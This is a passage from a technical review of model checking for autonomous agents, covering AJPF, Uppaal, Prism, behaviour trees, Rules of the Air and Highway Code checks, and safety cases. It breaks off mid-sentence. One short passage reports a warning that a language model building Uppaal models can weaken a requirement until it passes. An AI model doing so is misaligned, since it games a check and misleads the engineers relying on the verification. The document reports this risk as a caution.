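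The researchers did not run AJPF again, because the agent still exchanged the same messages in the same order. In one place they describe the agent code as unchanged and in another as having "only minor changes", but even a minor change would call for a new check.

The researchers ran Uppaal again for a leader and four other vehicles. It found no deadlocks, confirmed that vehicles could still join and leave, and gave the same time limits as before. The limits stayed the same because the researchers counted the wait for a free space as part of the time already allowed for a slow lane change.

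The platooning study reused an earlier Isabelle/HOL proof to show that reservations never overlap. Two reservations can begin to overlap only if one vehicle gets too close to another in its own lane, or if a vehicle turns a claim into a reservation where there is already an overlap. The proof assumes that vehicles never get too close in their own lane. The spatial controller prevents vehicles in the platoon from reserving space where there is an overlap, but the proof also assumes that all other vehicles follow the same rule. A human driver who swerves into a gap in the platoon would violate this assumption.

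The first assumption also seems to conflict with platooning. A vehicle that brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs more than 5 metres to stop from speeds above 32 km/h. At the normal spacing, its reservation would therefore overlap the vehicle in front almost all the time. The proof can apply to a moving platoon only if "braking distance" means the extra distance a vehicle needs when the one in front is braking too, but the paper doesn't define it that way.

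### Timed checking in 2025 and 2026

AJPF still has no clocks, a limitation that Benjumea and colleagues encountered in 2025. Recent progress has come mainly from work on timed models rather than agent programs.

*Practical Abstractions for Model Checking Continuous-Time Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim, Jamroga and colleagues, 2025) automates a simplification similar to the one in the platoon study. The user chooses variables to remove from an Uppaal model. A tool then works out which values those variables might have at each location, including extra values if necessary, and produces a smaller model with the same clocks. Kim and colleagues proved that any timed requirement that holds on all paths of the smaller model also holds for the original, provided it does not mention the removed variables.

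They tested this on a model of Estonian elections in which someone tries to coerce the voters. With four voters and three candidates, the best simplification reduced the number of states from 79 million to about 400,000. With five voters, verification ran out of memory on the original model but not on the simplified one. The platoon's reduced agent lacked this kind of proof. But the method starts from an Uppaal model, so someone would still have to translate the Gwendolen program correctly into Uppaal.

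Bernardeschi and colleagues also model the vehicles' motion in Uppaal, including wheel slip on wet or icy roads. Their model has no BDI agents. They estimate probabilities from repeated simulations, which does not give the guarantee of an exhaustive check.

Language models can now do much of the modelling work. UPPAAi, which Dolog and colleagues presented in October 2026, lets a language model build and edit Uppaal models, and Uppaal checks them. In one test, Claude examined a machine that should push black boxes off a conveyor belt. It found that the machine's only timer restarted when a second black box arrived, so the first went past without being pushed off. Claude gave each box its own timer, and Uppaal confirmed that the new design worked.

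Dolog and colleagues warn that a language model can also build the wrong model or weaken a requirement until it passes. They therefore trust a requirement only after it has failed on a deliberately broken version of the model. An engineer could change the platoon model so that the leader agrees before the gap has opened, then confirm that Uppaal reports a violation. That would show that the requirement can detect this fault in the model, but not that the model matches the leader's program.

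## Probabilities, other model checkers and other agent languages

In the platooning study, people built the Uppaal model of the agent partly by hand, so it might not match the program. AJPF can write the model itself for two other model checkers, Spin and Prism. Spin checks the same kind of temporal formulas as AJPF but much faster, and Prism calculates probabilities.

### Checking in two stages

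AJPF normally explores the program and checks the requirement at the same time. It numbers each program state and records which of the requirement's basic statements, such as `B(car, safe)`, are true there. In *Using Agent JPF to Build Models for Other Model Checkers* (2013), Dennis, Fisher and Webster separated the two tasks, so that AJPF generates the graph of numbered states once and Spin or Prism then checks formulas against it.

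The exported graph keeps every reachable state, every step between states and the truth of each statement that the user listed beforehand, but nothing else about the agent. An engineer who listed only "safe" and later wants to ask about `driver_brakes` has to run AJPF again. The export doesn't add clocks either, because a step has no fixed duration. AJPF also can no longer abandon a branch early, because that requires the formula that the other tool will check.

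Dennis and colleagues timed the method on a leader agent that assigns positions to four satellites. Their first formula was that the leader never believes something bad has happened. Each later formula added an assumption, such as that a satellite eventually holds its position after the leader assigns it one. The later formulas follow from the first, so they were useful only as a test of speed. The checks ran on a 2.8 GHz Core i7 MacBook with 8 GB of memory.

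| Assumptions in the formula | AJPF alone | Generating the graph | Spin | Graph and Spin together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 min 25 s | 5 min 17 s | 2 s | 5 min 19 s |
| 1 | 5 min 54 s | 5 min 50 s | 3 s | 5 min 53 s |
| 2 | 7 min 9 s | 6 min 28 s | 4 s | 6 min 32 s |
| 3 | 8 min 50 s | 7 min 34 s | 6 s | 7 min 40 s |
| 4 | 9 min 22 s | 8 min 27 s | 10 s | 8 min 37 s |
| 5 | failed | 8 min 51 s | 22 s | 9 min 13 s |

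The saving on one formula is small because generating the graph takes nearly all the time. The saving is larger if the engineer generates a single graph containing all the statements. Going by these figures, one graph and six Spin checks would take under 10 minutes, whereas AJPF took almost 37 minutes for the first five formulas. AJPF could not check the sixth because it ran out of stack memory while building the automaton.

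Dennis was less optimistic in 2024, writing that converting the graph often uses up the time that Spin saves. According to the manual, the main reason for exporting is access to Prism. For certification, a second tool needs its own evidence of reliability, but Spin has the advantage that its checking algorithm has been used far more than AJPF's.

### Markov chains and decision processes

In a *Markov chain*, the current state alone determines the probability of each possible next state. A *Markov decision process* also has choices with no probability attached, such as which of two plans an agent selects, and each option has its own set of probabilities for the next state. Prism computes the lowest and highest probability of an event over all the ways of making these choices.

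To use Prism with a Gwendolen program, the programmer writes the probabilities into the verification environment. AJPF still tries every option, but it labels each step with its probability and exports a Markov chain. But if two options lead to the same state, AJPF records only one of their probabilities, and Prism reports that the probabilities don't sum to 1.

A Markov chain has no nondeterministic choices, so AJPF must also assign a probability to each agent acting next. By default, all agents are equally likely. Nothing about real robots justifies this assumption, so an engineer should check whether the verification result depends on it.

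### A sensor that is right 98% of the time

Suppose the gap in front of the car is unsafe, and each sensor reading has a 2% chance of wrongly reporting "safe". The agent believes whatever the latest reading reports. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong belief in n readings is:

1 − 0.98ⁿ

Sensor errors are often not independent, because dirt on a lens affects many readings in a row. A small Markov chain can represent this:

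| Current reading | Next reading correct | Next reading wrong |
|---|---|---|
| correct | 99.8% | 0.2% |
| wrong | 10% | 90% |

This sensor is also right 98% of the time in the long run. In the extreme case, a fault present from the start might last throughout, so the readings are either all wrong or all right.

| While the gap is unsafe | Independent errors | Errors that tend to persist | One lasting fault |
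|---|---|---|---|
| At least one wrong "safe" in 5 readings | 9.6% | 2.8% | 2% |
| At least one in 10 readings | 18.3% | 3.8% | 2% |
| At least one in 50 readings | 63.6% | 11.3% | 2% |
| First three readings all wrong | 0.0008% | 1.6% | 2% |

Assuming that errors in successive readings are independent is pessimistic for an agent that trusts single readings, but dangerously optimistic if the engineer tries to improve safety by requiring three "safe" readings in a row. The calculated risk is then 1 in 125,000, but it could be 1 in 50 if a dirty lens causes the same error in all three readings.

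If the engineer knows only that the gap will stay unsafe for one to ten readings, they can leave the length as an open choice, which makes the model a Markov decision process. With independent errors, Prism would give a minimum probability of 2% and a maximum of 18.3%.

These figures do not affect AJPF's proof that the car accelerates only when the agent believes "safe", because the proof covers every sequence of percepts, including wrong ones. The stronger claim that the car never accelerates into an unsafe gap is false, since a single wrong reading gives a counterexample. Prism can estimate how often the car accelerates into an unsafe gap, which is more useful for deciding whether the sensor is good enough.

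A probability of 1 is also weaker than a proof that a property holds in every run. In one of the manual's examples, a robot searches a grid for a person who moves about at random. They could miss each other forever, so "the robot eventually finds the person" is false in some runs. Prism still gives it a probability of 1, because the chance of that happening is zero.

The probabilities have to come from outside the program, usually from tests. A sensor's overall accuracy can hide a high error rate when the gap is unsafe. If the sensor is right 98% of the time, the gap is unsafe 5% of the time, and all the errors occur then, the sensor is wrong in 40% of unsafe readings. The number of tests also limits how precisely the error rate is known. Twenty errors in 1,000 independent tests on unsafe gaps are consistent with an error rate from about 1.1% to 2.9%, which puts the risk of at least one error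 in ten readings between about 11% and 25%. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) describes newer models that represent uncertainty about the probabilities themselves, but AJPF exports only ordinary Markov chains.

Even with agreed probabilities, the formula can be misleading. Dennis and colleagues modelled an unmanned aircraft whose radar detects a potential collision 90% of the time, and Prism calculated a 90% chance that the aircraft would evade whenever a collision was possible. In the printed model, this figure covers only the first potential collision. When a second one arises, the aircraft's last action is still the first evasive manoeuvre, so the formula counts the second as evaded even if the radar misses it. If the radar had to detect both, the figure would be at most 81%.

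### AgentSpeak, CAN and GOAL

AgentSpeak is one of the best-known BDI languages, and Jason is a widely used Java interpreter for it. Before AJPF existed, Bordini, Fisher and others translated a restricted version of AgentSpeak into Spin's input language, and into Java for Java PathFinder. Spin was by far the fastest in the comparison, which used garbage-clearing robots as the example. In *Model Checking of vGOAL*, Yang and Holvoet (2024) object that the Spin approach checks an abstract version of the system instead of the real implementation, and that the translation is hard to understand.

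*A stochastically verifiable autonomous control architecture with reasoning* (Izzo, Qu and Veres, 2016) describes LISA, an architecture that changes the agent language to suit the model checker. Jason handles one event and carries out one action per reasoning cycle, so a model has to track all the events and actions still waiting. LISA handles all events at once and advances every active plan by one action per cycle. It also treats goals as ordinary beliefs. A state consists of the beliefs, the new events and the position reached in each plan. If no two plans have the same triggering condition, the model is a Markov chain. Otherwise it is a Markov decision process in which the choice of plan is nondeterministic.

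The example was a boat that searches for mines and may have to wait for instructions in rough seas. The decision-process version had 270,268 states and the Markov-chain version 157,072. Each took 38 seconds to build and about 2 seconds to check in Prism, on a dual-core 2.4 GHz Apple laptop with 16 GB of memory. The chance of completing the mission within 100 steps was about 64%. That figure depends on probabilities written into the program, such as a 60% chance that the operators tell the boat to continue. It therefore demonstrates the method but isn't evidence about a real boat.

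CAN (Conceptual Agent Notation) includes features that translations often leave out, such as recovery from failed plans. Archibald, Calder and colleagues encoded the language using bigraphs in *Modelling and verifying BDI agents with bigraphs* (2022). Bigraphs are diagrams that represent both where things are and how they are connected, and rewrite rules define how they can change (Archibald, Calder and Sevegnani, *Practical Modelling with Bigraphs*, 2024). For example, an intention can be linked to the event that led to it. *Observable and Attention-Directing BDI Agents for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2021) describes how the tool BigraphER applies the rules to generate a state graph and exports it to checkers such as Prism.

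The same group, Archibald, Calder and colleagues, then gave actions probabilistic outcomes in *Quantitative Modelling and Analysis of BDI Agents*, to represent problems such as failing actuators. *Quantitative Verification and Strategy Synthesis for BDI Agents* leaves the selection of events, plans and intentions open, so that a tool can look for the selections most likely to make a mission succeed. AJPF, by contrast, checks a program with its selection rules already fixed. *Verifying BDI Agents in Dynamic Environments* deals with external changes whose timing is hard to predict, the same problem that led Dennis and colleagues to supply percepts at random.

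A goal in GOAL describes a state to bring about, whereas in AgentSpeak it is in effect a procedure to carry out, as *Internalising Interaction Protocols as First-Class Programming Elements in Multi Agent Systems* (2017) explains. In *Agent Programming with Declarative Goals*, GOAL's designers presented a logic for proving GOAL programs correct, but it cannot express beliefs about beliefs or goals about beliefs. Alexander Birch Jensen later formalised GOAL in Isabelle, a proof assistant that checks every step of a proof. Proofs in Isabelle don't have to enumerate states, but a person has to guide them.

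Yang and Holvoet built an automatic tool for vGOAL, an extension of GOAL. It uses the language's own interpreter to generate a state graph, then passes the graph to the model checker NuSMV or to Storm, which handles probabilities. They tested it on a program for three warehouse robots, using a 2020 MacBook Air with an M1 chip and 16 GB of memory. With one delivery per robot, the smallest model had 1,799 states and took 90 seconds to generate. With three deliveries each, the largest had 45,743 states and took almost 7 hours to generate, while NuSMV checked it in 24 minutes. Generation time grew 277-fold while the number of states grew 25-fold, so generating the state graph remains the main bottleneck here too, even with a fast checker.

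### Behaviour trees

Many robots make their decisions with a *behaviour tree*, which has no built-in notion of goals or intentions. A simplified tree for the cruise-control car, ignoring the accelerator pedal, could look like this:

```
selector
   sequence:  driver braking?        then  leave braking to the driver
   sequence:  no "safe" reading?     then  brake
   sequence:  at the speed limit?    then  hold speed
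   accelerate
```

The program runs the tree from the top at regular intervals called ticks. Every node returns success, failure or "running". A sequence runs its children in order until one does not succeed, and a selector runs its children in order until one does not fail. The order of the branches therefore sets their priority. Nodes share data through a memory called the blackboard.

*BehaVerify* (Serbinowska, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that translates such trees for the model checker nuXmv. A direct translation makes each visit to a node a separate step, whereas BehaVerify treats a whole tick as one step, assuming that the surroundings change only between ticks. On a six-core Intel i7-10750H with 16 GB of memory, it checked a tree of 2,055 nodes in 2 seconds for one kind of formula and 154 seconds for an LTL formula. The direct translation exceeded the 5-minute limit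 on a tree of 519 nodes. The benchmark is easier than one might expect from its size, because the number of states depends on the variables and the largest tree has only 8,200 possible states.

The tool also found a fault in a published behavior tree for a drone. The drone was supposed to land when its battery became critical, but if it was already carrying out a navigation step, the tree resumed that step without checking the battery again. Gwendolen programmers can make the same mistake, because an agent tests a plan's guard only when it selects the plan.

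BehaVerify can include a neural network if the network's inputs have a limited number of values. Serbinowska and colleagues trained two networks to steer a drone around 22 obstacles on a 10-by-10 grid. They ran each network on all 10,000 combinations of position and destination and put the outputs in a table for nuXmv. Both networks always avoided the obstacles, but the one with 99.95% accuracy on its training data could get stuck and never reach its destination, while the one with 100% accuracy could not. A network repeats an error whenever it gets the same input, so treating errors as independent from one tick to the next would have hidden the problem.

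### Estimating by simulation

*Statistical model checking* simulates runs of a model until there are enough to estimate a probability. *AS2FM* (Henkel, Lampacrescia and colleagues, 2025) applies it to robots built with ROS 2, the current version of the Robot Operating System. The tool reads the behaviour tree directly, but engineers have to model the other software components and the robot's surroundings as state machines.

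In the case study, an assembly robot had to start a recovery in time if it dropped a block. The model included a clock, so the requirement could set a deadline. The estimated probability of meeting the requirement was only 0.499, because the tree checked for a fallen block only before starting to move it, and the robot in the model dropped half the blocks. After the researchers replaced one node with a version that keeps checking, the estimate rose to 1. Verification took less than a second on an i7-11850H with 32 GB of memory.

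That 1 is a statistical estimate, not a proof. The tool ran with 95% confidence and a maximum error of 0.01, which requires about 18,400 runs by one standard formula. A failure that happens once in 100,000 runs would have only about a 17% chance of appearing in that many runs. But the method can handle much larger models. On a grid-world robot, it was slower than BehaVerify up to a grid size of about 110, but its running time grew linearly while BehaVerify's grew exponentially.

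### When beliefs and goals are worth the cost

| Method | What it checks | Work left to people | What they have to trust, besides the checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| AJPF, alone or with export | The agent program, run by its interpreter | Writing the environment | The interpreter and any export |
| AgentSpeak in Spin | A translation of a restricted program | Keeping to the restrictions | The translator |
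| LISA in Prism | A model generated from the program | Supplying probabilities | The translator and the probabilities |
| CAN in bigraphs | The program under an encoding of CAN's rules | Modelling the surroundings | The encoding, and that the robot's interpreter follows it |
| GOAL in Isabelle | A proof about the program | Guiding the proof | The formal definition of GOAL |
| BehaVerify | A tree and its surroundings, written in the tool's language | Writing both | The translation and the code generator |
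| AS2FM | Simulated runs of a model of the whole robot | Modelling components and surroundings | The models and the sample of runs |

A behaviour tree would be enough for the single-lane cruise control. It might be safer than the published agent program, which never brakes if it starts up too close to the car in front. The tree above tests for a "safe" reading on every tick, so it would brake. The tree's requirements can still refer to beliefs, since an engineer can store the sensor's report on the blackboard separately from the true state of the gap.

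Explicit goals and intentions are more useful when a system has to keep pursuing a goal through waits, interruptions and changes of method. The satellites had to hold a position, switch fuel lines and report to a leader, and new faults arrived during repairs. A tree can do this too, but the programmer has to track unfinished tasks in variables or in nodes with memory, and the drone tree's error was in this tracking. A BDI interpreter tracks them the same way for every program, and a requirement can refer directly to the goals and intentions it records. If nobody needs to know what the system was trying to achieve, and every decision depends only on the current readings, the extra hours in AJPF are hard to justify.

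## Checking decisions against aviation, road and ethical rules

In most of the studies so far, the researchers chose the requirements themselves. When an agent replaces a pilot or driver, many requirements already exist in the official rules that pilots and drivers must follow.

Webster, Fisher and colleagues (2011) argue in *Formal Methods for the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems* for checking an agent's decisions against the Rules of the Air. The manufacturer of a conventional aircraft must show that the aircraft and its autopilot are safe, but can assume that a qualified crew will fly it. In an unmanned aircraft, software may make some of the pilot's decisions, so the manufacturer needs evidence about those decisions too. Pilots must follow the Rules of the Air, which cover matters such as collision avoidance. If a model checker proves that the agent's choices always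 conform to these rules, the agent decides as a pilot should, at least where the rules apply.

Pilots must pass many tests besides the one on the Rules of the Air, so *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020) calls checking an agent program against those rules "necessary, though not sufficient". The rules are also written for people, who can see other traffic, notice when two instructions conflict and use their judgement when obeying a rule would make things worse. An agent program can do these things only if someone builds in the ability.

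### Three rules of the air

The UK rules ran to about 15,000 words, and *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (2023) points out that some passages can be read in several ways. Webster and colleagues chose three rules, leaving out those with exact heights and distances. In the formulas, `exec` stands for the agent, which they called the Executive.

| Rule | Formal version |
|---|---|
| If two aircraft approach head-on and might collide, each turns right. | `[] (B(exec, objectIsApproaching) -> B(exec, direction(right)))` |
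| Near an aerodrome, make all turns to the left unless told otherwise. | `[] ((B(exec, changeHeading) & B(exec, nearAerodrome) & ~B(exec, toldOtherwise)) -> ~B(exec, direction(right)))` |
| Do not taxi without permission. | `[] (B(exec, taxiing) -> B(exec, taxiClearanceGiven))` |

The agent's 44 Gwendolen plans took the aircraft from the ramp to landing. Java code stood in for the sensors, the navigation system and air traffic control. AJPF proved all three formulas, taking minutes to hours on unspecified hardware. Spin took milliseconds for a simpler model of the aircraft.

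The researchers chose the first two rules partly because they can conflict. An aircraft that meets another head-on near an aerodrome cannot turn both right and left. The programmers gave priority to avoiding the collision. As a test, they removed this priority, and the aircraft turned right to avoid the other one, then immediately turned left again to navigate. AJPF found the fault when it checked the first formula.

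The same formula would miss a worse fault, an agent that ignores its sensor's warnings. In the plan printed in the paper, the agent adds the belief `objectIsApproaching` only after it has set its direction to the right. An agent that ignored the warnings would never hold this belief, so it would satisfy the formula. A requirement about the sensor's message itself would catch this fault.

Turning right is the wrong choice if the oncoming aircraft is already banking to its own left, because both aircraft would then move to the same side. Webster and colleagues added plans that take the other aircraft's apparent intention into account, and changed the requirement so that the agent had to turn left if the other aircraft was going left, and otherwise turn right. They used AJPF to verify that the agent met this requirement too. The researchers see no real conflict with the rules, because pilots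 must show *airmanship*, the good judgement expected of a competent pilot. But the researchers added the exception themselves rather than taking it from the rule book, so someone still has to decide whether it is the right one.

### Turning airmanship into formulas

Webster, Cameron and colleagues (2014), in *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation*, extended the work to 23 properties. Some came from the Rules of the Air and others from interviews with experts about airmanship. The new agent flew a simulated aircraft through eleven phases of flight and asked seven subsystems in turn for information. Four examples show how much a requirement can change on its way into a formula:

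| Requirement | What AJPF checked | What the formula leaves out or changes |
|---|---|---|
| Turn right to avoid a head-on collision. | If the agent believes there is an intruder, it eventually believes it is in the "emergency avoid" phase. | The route planner has to choose the right turn, and the formula sets no deadline. |
| Pay attention to air traffic control. | The agent keeps returning to the belief that it has asked the air traffic control subsystem for news. | The agent need not obey the instructions. |
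| Check the fuel before taxiing. | Whenever the agent orders a taxi route, it has a belief about the fuel level. | The level may be too low, or the reading out of date. |
| Do not set off if the destination is out of radio contact and has bad weather. | If this is so while the aircraft is at the ramp, it stays there for ever. | The aircraft could not leave even after the weather cleared. |

Two other collision rules have the same formula as the first example. One of them requires the commander to take "all possible measures" to avoid a collision. Webster and colleagues argue that the formula is adequate because entering the "emergency avoid" phase is the only thing this agent can do about an intruder. That is true of the program, but it makes the rule's requirements depend on the agent's design. If engineers later let the agent warn the other aircraft by radio, the formula would no longer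 cover all possible measures.

Some requirements would not appear in rules written for people. For example, the agent must stop trying to complete its mission once the mission is complete, and it must eventually delete each belief about its fuel level. AJPF found a violation of the fuel requirement after 5 minutes 41 seconds and 28 states. The agent received three fuel reports during a flight but deleted only two of them, so it could hold two beliefs about its fuel level at once and approve a route it did not have enough fuel to fly.

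After the researchers added the missing deletion, AJPF proved the property in 1 hour 58 minutes 46 seconds, with 365 states. Both runs took place in September 2012 on unspecified hardware. Simulated flights had not revealed the fault because the aircraft always had plenty of fuel.

### The 500-foot rule and flight simulation

Random percepts cannot show that an aircraft keeps 500 feet away from another, because they contain no distances. The researchers' first formula for this rule relied on a sensor alert to determine when the aircraft was too close. For a second version, they wrote a Java environment that tracked the positions, headings and speeds of the unmanned aircraft and one oncoming aircraft. They based it on a manoeuvre they had recorded in a flight simulator. The agent received the belief `separationUnsafe` exactly when the distance fell below 500 feet, and AJPF checked that this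 never happened.

They then compared the closest approach in this model with the simulator's, for a sensor that detects aircraft at 20,000 feet:

| Source | Closest approach |
|---|---|
| First model, in which the aircraft changes heading instantly | 1,129 ft |
| Revised model, in which it turns at 0.83 degrees per second | 929 ft |
| Flight simulator | 820 ft |

The comparison revealed an unrealistic assumption that AJPF could not have detected, since it does not check whether the environment model is realistic. With a single sensor range, the model has only one run, so the check is little more than a careful test. The researchers therefore used AJPF to check every range from 16,700 to 20,000 feet in one-metre steps, about a thousand cases, and the rule held in all of them.

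The revised model still overestimates the separation between the aircraft by 109 feet. With a shorter sensor range, the aircraft starts to turn later and passes closer, but the paper compares the model with the simulator only for a sensor range of 20,000 feet. The check also covers only one intruder, flying straight at a constant height. The simulated sensor reported any aircraft within range, whether or not it was on a collision course, so no part of the system judged whether there was a "danger of collision", which the rule requires a pilot to do.

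Webster and colleagues recommend using several environments because each has limitations. An environment that models distances can test a numerical rule, but it may never produce some situations that random percepts would cover.

### Junctions and the Highway Code

Alves, Dennis and Fisher (2021), in *A Double-Level Model Checking Approach for an Agent-Based Autonomous Vehicle*, applied the idea to three rules of the UK Highway Code:

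- **Rule 170:** watch for other road users, give way to pedestrians who have started to cross, and wait for a safe gap.
- **Rule 171:** stop at a Stop sign.
- **Rule 172:** give way to traffic on the main road at a Give Way sign.

They modelled the car and the junction in Uppaal, then wrote the agent in Gwendolen. Uppaal verified 18 properties, in a hundredth of a second or less. AJPF verified 12, each with 703 states and in 6 to 10 seconds, on a laptop with an Intel i7-8550U processor and 8 GB of memory. The most useful one, slightly simplified, says that the car enters only if it believes the gap is safe and nobody is crossing:

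```
[] (D(av, enter) -> ((B(av, safe_gap) || B(av, new_safe_gap)) & B(av, no_road_user)))
```

The Highway Code tells drivers to look all around and wait for a gap "large enough for you to do so safely". In the program, looking around is a single action that checks one square of a small grid. The environment then returns random values for whether anyone is there and whether the gap is safe. The proof shows that the agent acts in accordance with these values, but it does not cover seeing the road and judging the gap, which are the difficult parts of the rule for a driver.

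The result for Stop signs is weaker. The printed program adds the belief `stopped` as soon as the agent perceives the sign, without commanding a stop, and none of the 12 properties requires one. Two properties are meant to show that the agent applies the right rule for each sign. Both have the form "if the agent believes it has stopped, it always has a certain goal", with no "always" in front of the whole formula. The condition therefore applies only at the start of the run, when the agent does not yet have that belief, so both formulas are true whatever the agent does later.

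The Highway Code also doesn't say how long to watch or wait, so Alves and colleagues had to choose limits for the Uppaal model, such as one to five time units for waiting. They suggest that a digital version of the code should state such limits.

Two later projects concern translating traffic rules into a form that software can use. *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification* (2022) proposes turning the rules into timed automata, searching these for conflicts and deriving outline BDI plans from them. For example, "pedestrian ahead" would become a plan's guard. In *Mind the Gaps*, Sartor, Wyner and Contissa (2025) wrote junction rules in Logical English, a form of English that a program can translate into Prolog, and tried them in a traffic simulation. A traffic law expert could read such rules directly, which would help them check whether the formal version matches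 the original.

### When every option does harm

Rules for normal driving don't settle which of several collisions to choose. *A Rational Agent Controlling an Autonomous Vehicle* (Fernandes, Custodio and colleagues, 2017) describes a program for a taxi that carries passengers around a grid with fixed obstacles. If a collision is unavoidable, the taxi must choose an obstacle that would cause low damage or, if there is none, one that would cause moderate damage. AJPF verified this for a taxi with obstacles on three sides, exploring 25,465 states.

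"Damage" here means damage to the vehicle, so hitting a pedestrian could count as better than hitting a wall. The study had no pedestrians, but the same proof would hold if one of the "low damage" obstacles were a person.

Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016), in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, argue that an autonomous system will inevitably have to decide at some point whether to obey a rule at all. One way to make such choices is to rank the options by the harm they do. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, built a *consequence engine* that does this. It simulates each available action and gives every outcome a severity score. It then filters the actions for one kind of actor at a time, in order of priority:

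```
score(k, a) = total severity of action a's outcomes for actors of kind k
best(k, A)  = the actions in A with the lowest score for k
choice      = best(robot, best(human, A))
```

The robot picks whichever remaining action takes it closest to its goal. Suppose a person is walking towards a hole. An earlier version of the design suggested scores of 0 for staying safe, 4 for a collision and 10 for falling into the hole. With these scores, three possible actions might compare as follows:

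| Action | Human score | Robot score |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on to the goal while the person falls in | 10 | 0 |
| Block the person's way and collide | 4 | 4 |
| Do the same, but then fall into the hole | 4 | 14 |

The first filter removes the first action and the second filter removes the third action, so the robot blocks the person's way. It breaks the rule against collisions because every alternative is worse for the person or the robot.

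Adding up the scores can produce strange choices. The engine would let one person fall into the hole, which scores 10, to avoid minor collisions involving three people, which would score 12 in total. This problem doesn't arise in the study because it had only two humans.

The test used a five-by-five grid with a hole in the middle. At each step, the robot could move to any square, and each human had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole. AJPF proved that the robot always reaches its goal. It could not prove that the humans never fall in, because sometimes the hole lay between the robot and the person who needed help.

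Dennis and colleagues then proved a weaker property, that a human doesn't fall in if the robot believes both that the human is in danger and that its own path is clear. The printed formula puts "always" around the two beliefs alone, so read literally it applies only if the robot holds both throughout the run. Another property was that the engine only selects an action in which a human falls if a human would fall under every alternative.

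In earlier experiments, small physical robots had played the humans. When there was one "human", the rescuer robot saved it every time. When there were two, it saved at least one in about 58% of runs and both in 9%. An engine can therefore rank its options correctly and still fail to prevent harm, because the robot may be too far away or too slow.

The proofs also don't check whether the ranking is right. If an engineer put the robot's safety before the human's, the engine would choose the first action in the table and let the person fall. AJPF could still prove that the engine follows its ranking in every case. The property about human falls would fail, but only because someone had already decided that humans come first and written that into the formula.

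Dennis and Fisher (2024) argue that asking the people affected what they value is not enough to guarantee that a system is correct, and point out that some ethical dilemmas have no agreed solution. A proof can at least make the ranking explicit, so that people can debate it before anyone builds the robot.

### Safety cases and certification

Fisher, Collins and colleagues (2018), in *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems*, describe certification as a process that includes verifying a system against essential requirements set by a regulator. A manufacturer can present its evidence as a *safety case*, a structured argument in which each claim rests on evidence or on smaller claims. For the claim that an unmanned aircraft never taxis without permission, the argument might have these parts:

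| Claim | Possible evidence |
|---|---|
| The formula means what the rule means. | Review by pilots and the regulator |
| The agent believes it is taxiing only if it believes it has clearance. | Proof in AJPF |
| It believes it has clearance only if air traffic control gave it. | Tests of the radio link and message software |
| The aircraft taxis only when the agent believes it is taxiing. | Tests or proofs of the flight control system |
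| AJPF's result is reliable. | Assessment of the tool |

AJPF supplies one row, which is hard to establish by flight testing because tests can try only a few of the possible message orderings.

*Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams* (2021) describes a cockpit assistant that may switch to another sensor only when one is faulty and the pilot agrees. The researchers wrote the assistant in the agent language Soar and translated it for the model checker nuXmv, which verified the property. They acknowledged that the property did not perfectly match the original requirement. They also had to specify how the aircraft behaves, because otherwise the checker produced impossible counterexamples, such as an aircraft that stayed on the ground at full throttle.

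For the last row, Webster and colleagues wrote in 2014 that AJPF would need a rigorous *tool qualification*, an assessment of whether software is reliable enough to produce certification evidence, before the US or UK aviation authority could accept its results. They saw DO-178C, a 2011 standard for aircraft software with a supplement on formal methods, as a sign that such methods were gaining acceptance. Regulators would also need evidence about the sensors, the flight controls and the rest of the aircraft.

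Under international guidance from 2011, a remote pilot was essential for any unmanned aircraft flying near other civil aircraft. Webster and colleagues replied that even an aircraft with a remote pilot becomes autonomous whenever it loses contact with that pilot.

Alves and colleagues noted in 2021 that Arizona could issue a citation to the operator of an autonomous vehicle that broke traffic law. They also found that PAS 1882, a British standard for data from vehicle trials, did not require a record of which traffic rules a vehicle had used, or when. An agent program could easily produce that record if each plan named the rule it implements, as some of Alves and colleagues' plans did.

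In the nuclear industry, explanations matter as well as proofs. In 2021, representatives of the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation helped write principles for autonomous systems in hazardous places. Under these principles, autonomous components should be "as transparent and verifiable as possible". In response, *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (October 2022) proposes a design in which all of a robot's information passes through a BDI agent and an "Explainer". Nobody had yet implemented the design when the paper was written.

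The Explainer would answer two kinds of question. With a rover in a nuclear waste store, for example, an operator could ask why it went to waypoint C instead of B, and learn that it believed an obstacle was in the way. An inspector could ask why it can't go to waypoint X. The agent would then try out the instruction without moving, and report that X is too close to a storage drum.

This would help an inspector see whether the rover refuses for the right reason. But each question tests the agent only with the beliefs it holds at that moment, whereas AJPF can cover every combination of percepts that its environment supplies. The trial runs would also require changes to the agent's reasoning cycle, so the engineers would have to run AJPF on the changed version.

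None of these studies reports that a regulator has certified a deployed vehicle or robot based on such a proof. Costello and Xu (2020) wrote in *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Aerial Vehicles Decision-Making* that there was no clear way to certify an autonomous vehicle to make decisions reserved for qualified pilots. The studies do not show whether this has since changed.

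## A checked agent as a safety stop for an unchecked robot controller

Before a robot can inspect a nuclear waste store, its makers need evidence that its software is safe. The software may include dozens of programs for mapping, localisation and route planning, many of which use estimates from noisy sensors and are hard to prove correct. Engineers can leave those programs unverified and add a *supervisor*, a small separate program that can override them when it detects danger. There is far less to check in the supervisor because it only has to recognise dangerous situations and respond correctly.

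Safe-ROS, which Benjumea and colleagues presented in November 2025, uses a Gwendolen agent as the supervisor. The agent has no mission or goals and does nothing most of the time, whereas the agents in most of the earlier studies decided what a car, satellite or rover should do next. The design follows a practice from the nuclear, chemical and oil industries, where a *safety instrumented function* takes one specific action under set conditions, such as closing a valve when the pressure gets too high.

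### From a lidar reading to zero speed

The robot is an AgileX Scout Mini, a commercial four-wheeled robot with a lidar, which measures distances by laser. Its navigation software is mostly standard ROS packages. One package flattens the lidar's three-dimensional scan into a two-dimensional one, others estimate the robot's position on a stored map, and a planner called `move_base` sends velocity commands. Sensor noise or a wrong position estimate can make the planner steer the robot too close to an object.

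The safety requirement is that the robot must stop immediately when it detects an obstacle within 5 cm. The system carries this out as follows:

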